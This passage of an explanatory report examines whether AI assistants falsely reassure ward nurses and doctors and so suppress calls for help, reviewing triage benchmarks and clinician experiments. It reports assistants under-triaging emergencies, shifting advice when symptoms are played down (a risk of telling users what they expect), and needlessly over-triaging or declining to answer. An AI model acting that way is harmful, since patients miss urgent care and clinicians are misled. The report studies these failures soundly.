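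Since June 2025 hospitals have also recorded whether the patient's early warning score would have triggered escalation anyway. It would have in 439 of the 2,255 deterioration calls with a score beforehand. These look like failures to act, since the score had already reached the threshold for escalation and someone still felt the need to phone another team. The reviewers changed the treatment or moved the patient in 360 of these 439 calls (82%).

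In the other 1,816 cases the score would not have triggered anything, but the review still led to a change in 1,248 (69%). A person had noticed something that the score hadn't captured. A reassuring number or answer could do the most damage in these cases, if staff used it to dismiss the person who noticed. NHS England rightly warns against using the figures to compare ways of detecting deterioration. People call when they are dissatisfied, so the sample leaves out every patient whose score rose and whose doctor came promptly. It is also unknown how many of the changes would have happened an hour later without the call.

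Going around the hierarchy has its own difficulties. An interim evaluation at three hospitals found that patients, families and staff felt the rule helped them be heard, but that isolated people, those with cognitive impairments and those who struggle with the language face barriers to using it. In a survey of 2,047 members of the public, only 32% had heard of it. An anonymous outreach nurse writes in Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026) that growing awareness has brought more calls about complaints and waiting times. The nurse's hospital had run a similar service for years, which used to get five to ten calls a month.

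The government extended the rule to all maternity services in June 2026 (Department of Health and Social Care, *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services*, 2026), and every accident and emergency department should have it by March 2028. A nurse whose colleagues dismiss her worry because an AI assistant gave a reassuring answer could use the helpline. But the published figures don't include the reasons a ward team had not responded, so they would not show whether an AI answer had played a part.

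## Whether AI assistants reassure when they should warn

Reassurance from an AI assistant can stop a clinician from making a justified call for help only if the assistant sometimes reassures when a patient is in danger. Researchers can test whether this happens by giving an assistant written cases and comparing its advice with what doctors think the patient needs. They usually measure under-triage, which means assigning a case less urgency than it needs. Most of these tests imitate a member of the public at home asking whether to go to hospital, so their results don't apply directly to a nurse at a bedside.

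### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for the public's health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, a team led from Mount Sinai in New York, began the tests reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. They gave the system each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, and collected 960 responses.

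The prompt required the system to choose one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three of the researchers, all physicians, had set the correct level using published guidelines. For half the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

In 33 of the 64 responses to clear emergencies (51.6%), ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It was also too cautious about minor problems, recommending a doctor's visit in 64.8% of responses to cases where the patient could safely have stayed at home.

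Most of the missed emergencies concerned one patient, a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. The version of the case with measurements included a slightly raised blood carbon dioxide level, which in this situation suggests that the lungs are beginning to fail. One response described it as "an early sign you're not ventilating as well" but added that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure. Another described the patient's ability to talk in full sentences as "reassuring". Of the 32 responses about this patient, 28 advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

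Staff following the early warning score would have escalated sooner. With 22 breaths a minute, an oxygen saturation of 93% to 94% and a pulse of 102, this patient would score 4 or 5 even if every other measurement was normal. On a Copenhagen ward, the on-call doctor would have to come and see a patient with that score.

The other five misses concerned a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Ramaswamy and colleagues found all five in the version of the case that included laboratory results. With only the symptoms, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department all 16 times. With the results, some of its answers correctly named ketoacidosis but described the normal potassium or stable vital signs as reassuring. Five answers about one invented patient can't establish a pattern, but any such effect would matter on wards,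 where staff nearly always have some normal results to enter.

### Four vignettes

The 52% figure depends on very few cases. The 64 responses came from four vignettes covering two illnesses, and the asthma patient accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. When the researchers later tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta), ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Adding these to the original emergencies would lower the under-triage rate to 17%. A journal reviewer objected that the system did better on emergencies than the paper had first suggested. The same reviewer noted that changing the patient's race or gender hardly affected the answers, so the 960 responses were not really 960 separate tests.

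In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate the result with six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the basic version of all 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, and changed how the question was presented and how the model had to answer.

| Question and answer format | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes | Correct answers on all 60 vignettes |
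|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, with a forced choice of level | 17% | 82% |
| Original wording, answer in prose | 35% | 81% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message, answer in prose | 50% | 79% |
| Same patient's message, answer in one letter | 21% | 84% |

Accuracy on all 60 vignettes barely changed, but under-triage of the four emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%. ChatGPT Health itself had under-triaged one of the four in their basic versions, so the fairest comparison for the 17% is 25%, although that figure is based on only four answers.

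The prose answers explain much of the gap. When a patient described symptoms of ketoacidosis without any test results, the models typically said it looked like ketoacidosis and told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or there was no way to check. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then sorted all the prose answers, including their own, into the four levels. They were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies, so they often recorded this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". When the same message required a one-letter answer, the models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs.

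In the team's earlier experiment, models looked less safe in forced choices than in prose. With the team's own asthma case, three of five models chose the emergency department in 0% to 24% of forced-choice runs but recommended it in every prose answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also concede that each format produced a fresh response, so a model may have given different advice in prose as well as being scored differently.

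The benchmark's correct answers are also in some doubt. A physician who reviewed a sample of the prose answers did not think the asthma patient necessarily needed the emergency department. Among 15 contested answers, the physician's own choice of urgency fell within the benchmark's accepted range six times. This was one physician reviewing a deliberately difficult sample, so the result doesn't overturn the labels, which three physicians had agreed on. But if the asthma label is wrong, most of the 33 misses would no longer count as misses.

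The replication did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in the researchers' region, so it can't refute the finding that a product in public use repeatedly told a patient with worsening asthma to wait. But it does undermine using the 52% figure to estimate how often AI assistants miss emergencies.

### Today or now

In both studies, when the AI assistants missed an emergency, they typically recognised a problem but allowed too much time for getting care. They never said that a patient with an emergency needed no care. ChatGPT Health's wrong answers all advised seeing a doctor within two days, and the six models' prose answers all recommended same-day care.

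For someone at home, same-day care with clear instructions about when to go straight to hospital may be good advice. The physician who reviewed the prose answers rated 20 of 23 as safe. But on a ward, same-day advice can allow too long a delay. If the assistant recommends at half past four, when the woman in the invented example has a score of 9, that a doctor see her today, the junior doctor could follow that advice by mentioning her to the surgeon on the morning round, even though the protocol requires a doctor at her bedside within 15 minutes. An answer that sounds concerned can therefore prevent a call about as effectively as a reassuring one.

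A lenient measure of safety can hide serious errors. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026) tested models on triage cases from Nigerian primary care. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, referred all 100 emergencies to a hospital or doctor the same day or sooner, so it looked perfectly safe by the usual standard. But in 77 of them it advised same-day referral when the patient needed immediate referral, a delay that could easily be fatal with bacterial meningitis or severe sepsis. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much larger model, mostly erred by recommending too much urgency.

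Conditional answers may work better on a ward than at home. In the replication, 60% of the prose answers made the urgency depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% included a question for the patient. A patient at home may have no ketone meter, but a nurse can usually get a reading in minutes and type it in. The original test didn't allow clarifying questions, and the replication stopped after the first answer, so neither measured what the models would have advised once they had the missing information. If the first answer was reassuring enough, though, a nurse might not send a second message.

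### When someone plays down the symptoms

Half of the ChatGPT Health prompts included a remark that made light of the problem, for example from a friend or relative. In borderline cases, where two levels of urgency were acceptable, the remark made the system more likely to change its recommendation. With the remark, 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) differed from the system's answer to the basic version of the case, compared with 8 of 240 (3.3%) without it. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), using a statistical model that allows for differences between cases. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 4.5.

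The odds ratio of 11.7 counts changes in both directions, so it does not mean that playing down symptoms makes an assistant 11.7 times as likely to reassure. Of the 40 changed recommendations, 21 were less urgent and 19 were more urgent. Nearly all of the borderline answers stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In clear cases that needed a doctor within two days or sooner, under-triage was slightly less common with a remark playing down the symptoms (13.4%) than without one (17.9%), though the difference could well be due to chance.

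The study is good evidence that an irrelevant remark can change the advice in borderline cases, but weak evidence that it makes the advice more reassuring. Still, a shift towards reassurance would matter more on a ward than these numbers indicate, because a nurse who asks about a borderline patient may already half believe that the cause is pain and word the question accordingly. If the assistant leaned towards her opinion, its answer would repeat her own reassurance but look like a second opinion. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), an opinion paper on AI triage, suggests that agreeable, credulous models could make unsafe advice more likely. Nobody seems to have tested this with questions written by nurses.

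### Psychiatric emergencies and stated confidence

The broadest test so far covers psychiatry. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave 112 vignettes to 15 chatbots, most of which had come out in the previous year. The vignettes, written by an AI model and checked by a psychiatrist, ranged from problems that could wait for a routine appointment to emergencies that needed immediate assessment.

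The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours. The rate was 8.1% when the researchers counted only vignettes that at least three-quarters of a separate group of clinicians had rated as emergencies. As in the asthma case, the explanations treated the absence of a textbook danger sign as reassuring. They often said that the person was deteriorating severely or could no longer stay safe, but justified the delay on the grounds that the person had no active suicidal intent or was not currently violent.

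The chatbots stated high confidence in all 23 answers, but they did so in 95.6% of all their ratings, so a high rating carried almost no information. Even if wrong answers had been no more confident than right ones, there would have been roughly a one in three chance of all 23 being rated high. ChatGPT Health's percentages were not much more informative, averaging 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that its confidence did not predict accuracy within the same case. A nurse couldn't use the stated confidence to tell correct reassurance from false reassurance.

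The chatbots chose the wrong triage level in about 47% of all trials, but 763 of the 786 errors recommended too much urgency rather than too little. The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to exaggerate the urgency of other cases more. When the prompt left out the four levels and asked for a one-sentence recommendation instead, the chatbots caught 96.2% of emergencies, up from 94.4%. So asking for free text doesn't always increase measured under-triage, although it did in the replication of the ChatGPT Health study.

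These findings don't fit well with the idea that chatbots generally lean towards reassurance. Psychiatry may be a special case, since developers have had reason to make their models especially careful about mental health. Even in psychiatry, warnings can be inconsistent. In one scenario involving suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 responses without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results, although normal blood tests don't indicate whether someone is suicidal. In another scenario, the banner appeared more often when results were included.

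### Why the right diagnosis is not enough

The strongest recent evidence that AI can diagnose correctly comes from a study published in *Science* in October 2026, which Microsoft AI announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The company's system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians who could look things up correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency department cases, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

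The physicians were generalists working alone, and in practice specialists would handle many of the hardest cases. But the gap is large, and it doesn't seem to depend entirely on Microsoft's arrangement of agents. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that much of the improvement came from the underlying models, according to the study's own data, with the best results from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. As of late 2026, a lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason assistants give false reassurance.

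However, the study scored diagnoses, while ward staff have to decide how urgently to act. ChatGPT Health could name ketoacidosis correctly and still recommend waiting. An asthma patient who goes from wheezing to exhaustion has the same diagnosis but needs help much more urgently. MAI-DxO could also gather test results before giving a diagnosis, whereas a nurse often has to decide whether to call for help before anyone has ordered a test.

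An assistant can also give false reassurance by reporting only the most likely diagnosis. Suppose it concludes that the woman in the invented example has an 80% chance of being in pain and a 20% chance of having pneumonia. Pain is the more likely diagnosis, but the 20% risk of pneumonia is above the 10% threshold for calling in the earlier example. An assistant that answered "pain" for every such patient would be right about four in five and give false reassurance about the rest.

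Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, used this distinction to re-examine the ChatGPT Health vignettes. They asked each model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, what the patient should do. Comparing the two answers shows how high that probability must be before the model recommends emergency care, and therefore how much more weight it gives to avoiding a missed emergency than to avoiding a needless visit.

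The models, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, were very good at telling emergencies from non-emergencies. Given one of each at random, they would assign the emergency a higher probability of being an emergency about 95% to 99% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, without more needless referrals. Much of the original failure therefore seems to come from a badly placed threshold for calling a case an emergency. The threshold can't explain all of it, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. The researchers could not investigate further because the version tested in January was no longer available.

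The default thresholds also varied between models, and sometimes within one model depending on how much it reasoned before answering. If a hospital switches to a newer version, its assistant might recommend a call more or less readily, even though no one chose that change.

### Newer models

Yamin and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Without special instructions, these models caught 94% to 100% of the clear emergencies, compared with 48% for ChatGPT Health. They raised false alarms in 12% to 28% of the other cases, compared with about 10% for ChatGPT Health.

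In the earlier model of the nurse's decision, she puts the risk at 20% and calls if it is above 10%. Reassurance from an assistant as accurate as ChatGPT Health was in January would leave a risk of about 13%, so she should still call. With the worst of the newer AI models' figures (94% of emergencies caught and 28% false alarms), the remaining risk would be about 2%. She could reasonably decide not to call, and would usually be right. She would also have good reason to trust the next reassuring answer, and that kind of trust is how reliable automation makes people careless.

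But the 94% to 100% comes from the same four emergency vignettes, each in 16 variations, so it has the same weakness as the original 52%. The researchers also phrased the question differently, and the replication suggests that this alone can change the result. When they included patients whom physicians were unsure whether to send to the emergency department or to a doctor within two days, the models ranked the cases less accurately, scoring 88% to 94% on the same measure. A nurse is more likely to ask about such patients than about someone having an obvious stroke.

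### Assistants made for clinicians

OpenEvidence is an assistant for physicians that searches the medical literature before it answers, so it is closer than ChatGPT Health to what ward staff might use. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave it the same 960 prompts used to test ChatGPT Health.

| | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
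| Clear emergencies under-triaged | 51.6% | 12.5% |
| With measurements | 56.2% | 0% |
| With symptoms and history only | 46.9% | 25% |
| Patients who could stay at home, over-triaged | 64.8% | 68.0% |
| Effect of playing down symptoms (odds ratio) | 11.7, borderline cases only | 1.08, no clear effect |

The second row is the most encouraging for a ward, where staff can take measurements. OpenEvidence recommended the emergency department every time the prompt included them. But the row covers only one patient with asthma and one with ketoacidosis, in 16 variations each, and the prompts read as if the patients had written them. These results don't show that the assistant never gives false reassurance when a nurse enters a full set of vital signs.

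OpenEvidence declined to choose a level in 65 of the 960 responses, always for less urgent cases without measurements. This avoids false reassurance, but it may not help someone who has to make a decision during the night.

Assistants may also be better at sounding helpful than at judging urgency. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), clinicians rated two versions of a patient-facing triage tool. They gave the highest marks for communication with patients and case summaries, and the lowest for asking enough questions, diagnostic accuracy and the appropriateness of the recommended urgency. If the same is true of assistants on wards, a nurse can learn little about whether an answer's reassurance is sound from how clear and well organised it is.

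### What the assistant doesn't know

Almost all of these tests give the model a complete description of the patient, but real people leave things out. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a hospital physician at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues. On its own, the language model gave accurate diagnoses and triage advice for common medical scenarios, but its accuracy fell sharply when members of the public described those scenarios to it. Some participants gave incomplete information or misread the answer, and the model sometimes gave too much weight to a single term.

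Nurses would presumably do better, since they know which measurements matter, but they would still have to decide what to type. Suppose the nurse in the invented example enters a breathing rate of 22, a temperature of 37.8 and bowel surgery two days ago. An assistant could sensibly suggest pain first. If she adds that the rate was 16 four hours earlier and that the patient looked uncomfortable enough to make her stop, the same assistant might tell her to call the doctor. A good assistant might ask for the earlier readings. None of these studies tested whether assistants do so. Nor did any of them give a model a ward patient whose measurements worsen through the night and record when it first advised a call.

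## Whether clinicians act on a wrong or calming answer

A wrong answer from an AI assistant does no harm if the nurse or doctor calls for help anyway. People who think reassurance suppresses escalation expect clinicians to often accept it even when it is wrong, while those who think AI increases escalation expect clinicians to act on its warnings and mostly disregard reassurance that doesn't fit the patient. Clinicians received wrong AI advice in several experiments, but these mostly measured doses and diagnoses. Only one also measured whether clinicians wanted a senior's help.

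### Thirty-eight physicians and a mannequin

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) studied 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward at Imperial College London. The ward had a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the bedside nurse. In each scenario, the patient supposedly had sepsis. The physician examined the patient, chose doses of fluid and of noradrenaline (a drug that raises blood pressure) for the next hour, and said whether they wanted support from a senior colleague, or a second opinion if they were senior themselves. A screen then showed doses supposedly recommended by an AI, which the researchers had made up, and the physician answered the same questions again.

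Each physician saw six patients, four with safe advice and two with unsafe advice, which makes 228 trials.

| | Trials | Physician wanted senior help |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI advice | 228 | 40% |
| After safe advice | 152 | 36% |
| After unsafe advice | 76 | 57% |

The rise in requests for help after unsafe advice was statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the fall after safe advice was not. Based on the standard errors, the true change after safe advice could be anything from a fall of about 14 percentage points to a rise of about 6. The study therefore provides no good evidence that sound AI advice makes physicians less likely to ask for help, but it can't rule out a sizeable effect. Some physicians may also have dropped a request while others made a new one, leaving only a small net change. If there was a real fall, part of it may have been sensible, because a physician whose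 plan matches good advice has less need to consult a senior.

None of this tests false reassurance. The unsafe advice was an extreme dose, such as a steep increase in noradrenaline for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. An intensive care physician can see that such a dose is wrong, which is presumably why more of them wanted help. A falsely reassuring answer doesn't look wrong, because the same words would be true of most patients with the same measurements. An extreme underdose comes closer to false reassurance, since it treats a patient in shock as if they needed little support, but the main results don't separate underdoses from overdoses. Nobody in the simulation had to decide whether to be worried either, because the patients were already in intensive care.

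Asking for help was also unusually easy. The physicians were under no time pressure, and they only had to tell the researchers that they wanted a senior, not actually wake one. In real practice, physicians would probably ask less often and might be more easily dissuaded.

Festor and colleagues report that 92% of unsafe AI recommendations were "rejected". The researchers asked physicians whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give the drugs automatically, and physicians said yes for 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% also includes trials in which the physician let the unsafe dose through but asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior would probably catch the error. Physicians let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, and asked for help with about seven of those 13. If a calming answer also removed the wish to ask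 for help, a senior would not have the chance to catch those errors.

Physicians with under five years in intensive care, who would be the ones on the ward at night, asked for a second opinion more often than their seniors (70% against 28%). They stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations on their own, but did about as well as the seniors when requests for help were counted.

### The scripted nurse

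In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about whether to stop the AI. Only two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping an unsafe recommendation to accepting it. Nobody switched the other way, although few had accepted the unsafe advice to begin with.

For most of these physicians, the nurse was arguing for a dangerous dose, so their stubbornness was good. It would be more worrying if the nurse were right. The results are consistent with the hierarchy view, which holds that a doctor who has settled on a plan will not drop it because a nurse objects. They are equally consistent with doctors ignoring the nurse because the arguments were bad. A version of the experiment in which the AI's answer is reassuring and the nurse is worried would distinguish between these explanations.

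Eye-tracking glasses recorded usable data for half of the physicians. These physicians' gaze settled on the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (about 960 fixations against 700), but they didn't look more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin. A companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), found no clear increase in attention to the AI's explanations either, though a study of 19 physicians could easily miss one. The physicians rated the explanations as useful (3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4), but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at the explanations.

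Physicians did not go back to the patient even when the advice struck them as odd. They had examined the patient only minutes earlier, and a mannequin's chart would have changed little since then, so they may have seen no point. On a ward, though, a nurse would catch a warning sign she had missed by checking the patient again, and a calm answer gives her less reason to do that than a strange one does.

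### Planted errors

A plausible wrong diagnosis is much harder to spot than an extreme dose. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual references. The researchers gave a random half of the physicians access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, they planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

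Nobody had to read the recommendations, but about 70% of the physicians did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points lower (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points lower (10.0 to 26.6) |

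These averages presumably cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups saw the same sound advice. If so, the loss on the three altered cases may have been closer to 28 points than 14, and larger still among the physicians who read the advice. The AI course did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice. It is impossible to tell whether the course helped at all, because every physician in the trial had taken it.

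According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for listing the findings that supported or opposed each one, and for proposing up to three next steps. The next steps are the closest the trial comes to a decision to escalate, but the main outcome combines them with the other scored items. The planted errors were also not necessarily calming, since a wrong diagnosis can be more alarming than the right one.

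The registration also lists only two groups, both with AI advice, so the 14 points are the difference between mostly good advice and half-bad advice, not the harm done by the bad advice. If physicians working alone would have scored 80%, the unaltered advice added about 5 points and the altered advice took away about 7. If they would have scored 73% alone, the altered advice did no net harm, and the physicians who received it only missed out on a benefit. Which of these is closer to the truth matters a lot to a hospital deciding whether to give its staff an assistant.

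### Wrong advice from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source misleads people. A physician who reads a colleague's mistaken note will probably do worse too. On this reading, the trial confirmed that misinformation harms diagnosis, but it didn't show that AI misleads physicians more than other sources do.

The objection has merit, because following wrong advice is automation bias only if the advice got more weight than it deserved. The physicians who saw the unaltered recommendations got the first-choice diagnosis right about nine times in ten, so the model's advice on these cases was presumably good. The other physicians weren't told that half of their recommendations contained deliberate errors. Even a perfectly rational user would score lower if a normally reliable source had been secretly altered in this way.

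A third group of physicians could show which of the two readings is right. This group would receive the same recommendations word for word, including the planted errors, but the researchers would attribute the advice to a human colleague. If Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right, these physicians should do as badly as those who thought the advice came from ChatGPT. If people defer to AI in particular, the third group should do better. A fourth group with no advice would show how much of the gap is due to harm from the advice.

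The limited evidence on whether AI advice influences people more than human advice is mixed. The experiment in Sánchez's review found little difference between the two, but Festor and colleagues cite earlier work, including their own on prescribing in sepsis, in which AI advice influenced people's decisions more. The answer may depend on the task and on who gives the human advice.

Why a nurse believed a wrong answer hardly matters to the patient, but it matters a good deal for deciding what to do about it. A course on the weaknesses of AI won't help much if the problem is that people believe plausible statements, whatever the source. If an assistant and the nurse in charge are equally persuasive when they are wrong, the safer one to ask is the one that is wrong less often about this kind of patient. The comparison should also account for scale, because a model that tends to attribute fast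 breathing after surgery to harmless causes will do so on every ward that uses it, while a mistaken colleague misleads the people on one shift.

### When a citation seems to support the answer

An experiment from August 2026 suggests that citing sources can make an assistant's wrong answers harder to catch, even though readers can check the sources.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant called CORA, which retrieves passages from guidelines and textbooks and cites them. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions (736 decisions in total). They first answered alone. Then they saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to keep their original answer.

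The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 improving and only one getting worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. On a ward, some mistakes do more harm than others, so making more corrections than new errors doesn't guarantee a net benefit. If one missed case is as bad as nine needless calls, the rate used earlier, then 23 missed cases would outweigh 110 needless calls avoided. Real gains and losses would be more mixed, and some of the corrections would catch cases that would otherwise have been missed.

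The more worrying result concerns decisions where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| | Physician thought at least one citation supported CORA | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

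Physicians resisted a wrong answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) when no citation seemed to support it, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when one did. In the other 15, they gave up their own correct answer. The samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 35% figure runs from 17% to 53%, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

The cause is much less certain. The researchers did not vary the citations. They showed physicians CORA's answer before asking them to judge the citations, so physicians may have judged the citations supportive partly because they already believed the answer. The questions on which a wrong answer looked well supported may also have been harder, which would make a physician's first answer closer to a guess and easier to give up. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the experiment can't show that citations made physicians more likely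 to believe an answer.

Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with CORA's mistakes. The table accounts for only 17 of the 23 right answers that physicians abandoned. By subtraction, CORA had also given the right answer in the other six cases, so a few physicians apparently changed a right answer even though CORA agreed with it. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the assistant's effect from the effect of thinking again.

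Their explanation is still plausible, and it fits the ward well. A source can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question. If an assistant tells the nurse that shallow breathing is common after abdominal surgery and cites a review that says so, checking the citation would only confirm that the assistant reported the review accurately. She might take that as confirmation that the patient was fine.

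### Confident wording

No published trial with clinicians appears to have tested whether confident wording makes a calming answer more persuasive. Researchers could test this by showing clinicians the same advice about the same patient, in a confident version or a tentative one, and counting how many still escalate.

The most closely related study surveyed members of the public rather than clinicians. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. The chatbot's answers varied in how confident they sounded and whether they were accurate, and about half carried a disclaimer.

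The chatbot's tone made little difference, and participants thought it sounded confident even when the researchers had classed its wording as tentative. Inaccurate advice had a much larger effect, lowering trust by about 2 points on a seven-point scale. But participants did not always notice the errors that mattered most. Of the 115 participants, 27% agreed that the inaccurate advice about chest pain was accurate, as did 36% for headache and 11% for heartburn. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion.

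This is weak evidence that tone doesn't matter. The study used only three exchanges for each health problem, and they differed in several ways at once, so a confident answer and a tentative one usually also gave different advice. The researchers did not shuffle the exchanges, so everyone could have seen them in the same order, and no clinician checked which answers were accurate. Participants reported what they would do in an imaginary situation. The study does suggest that a few hedging words may not make a fluent answer sound unsure.

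It is also hard to change how confident an answer sounds without changing its content. "This is pain" is a stronger claim than "this may well be pain", so a nurse who calls less often after the first version might be responding reasonably to the claim rather than to the confident style. To separate the two, both versions would have to give the same probability of something serious, say 15%, and differ only in the style of the surrounding sentences.

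### Comfort from agreement

In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study with trainee general practitioners in Germany, most participants said that language models made them feel less uncertain, mainly by confirming an assessment they had already made. One described "a false sense of security" when the AI comes up with the same idea, and said the relief had an aftertaste. Participants also said that a model could sound very sure, and that its limits became clear only when someone challenged it.

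*The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* calls this "borrowing comfort". The paper also argues for assistants that wait for a question. To write one, a clinician has to pick out the features of the case that matter, which is already part of clinical reasoning. When a tool reads the record and offers a recommendation unprompted, the clinician doesn't have to do this and may skip the reasoning too.

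The interviews fit with the double counting described earlier. They also suggest that measuring only diagnoses could miss an effect. An AI answer that changes nobody's diagnosis would not show up in the trials by Qazi and Chanda and their colleagues, because the physician's answer would be the same before and after. It could still matter on the ward. The nurse who thought at two o'clock that the patient was probably in pain, but meant to mention her to the doctor just in case, might still think it was pain and no longer call the doctor.

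A reassuring answer might also keep influencing clinicians after the facts that justified it have changed. In the experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians saw an AI's classification of each patient, decided whether to give a treatment, and then saw the outcome. They had trouble learning from outcomes that contradicted the AI. If that holds at the bedside, part of the danger of a calming answer at two o'clock is that it will still affect how the nurse reads the measurements at half past four. The experiments left out nearly everything else a clinician would know, such as the patient's history. The researchers also didn't tell participants whether the AI had been validated, and suspect that participants assumed it had. An early warning score of 9 also contradicts a calming answer much more clearly than a run of disappointing outcomes does.

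### The public choosing a level of care

The largest experiment on choosing how urgently to seek help, which is the trial Ranji described, used members of the public. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomised 1,298 UK adults to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the NHS website. Each person read up to two of ten scenarios and chose among five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

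The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the models chose it less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group, who didn't use them. The people using models were also less likely than the control group to name a condition that could explain the symptoms, and less likely to name a dangerous one.

Participants in every group, including those who had no chatbot, tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 chose slightly more urgent care than the control group, though the difference was not significant by the researchers' standard. These results show no sign that a chatbot reassures people more than an ordinary web search does, and they faintly suggest the opposite. They are some of the better evidence against the suppression view, although they describe the average case rather than cases where the chatbot's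 answer was wrong.

The individual conversations look worse than the averages. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Several users asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which gave the model little opportunity to raise anything else. A tired nurse might well ask a similar question, such as whether a patient's symptom could just be pain. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

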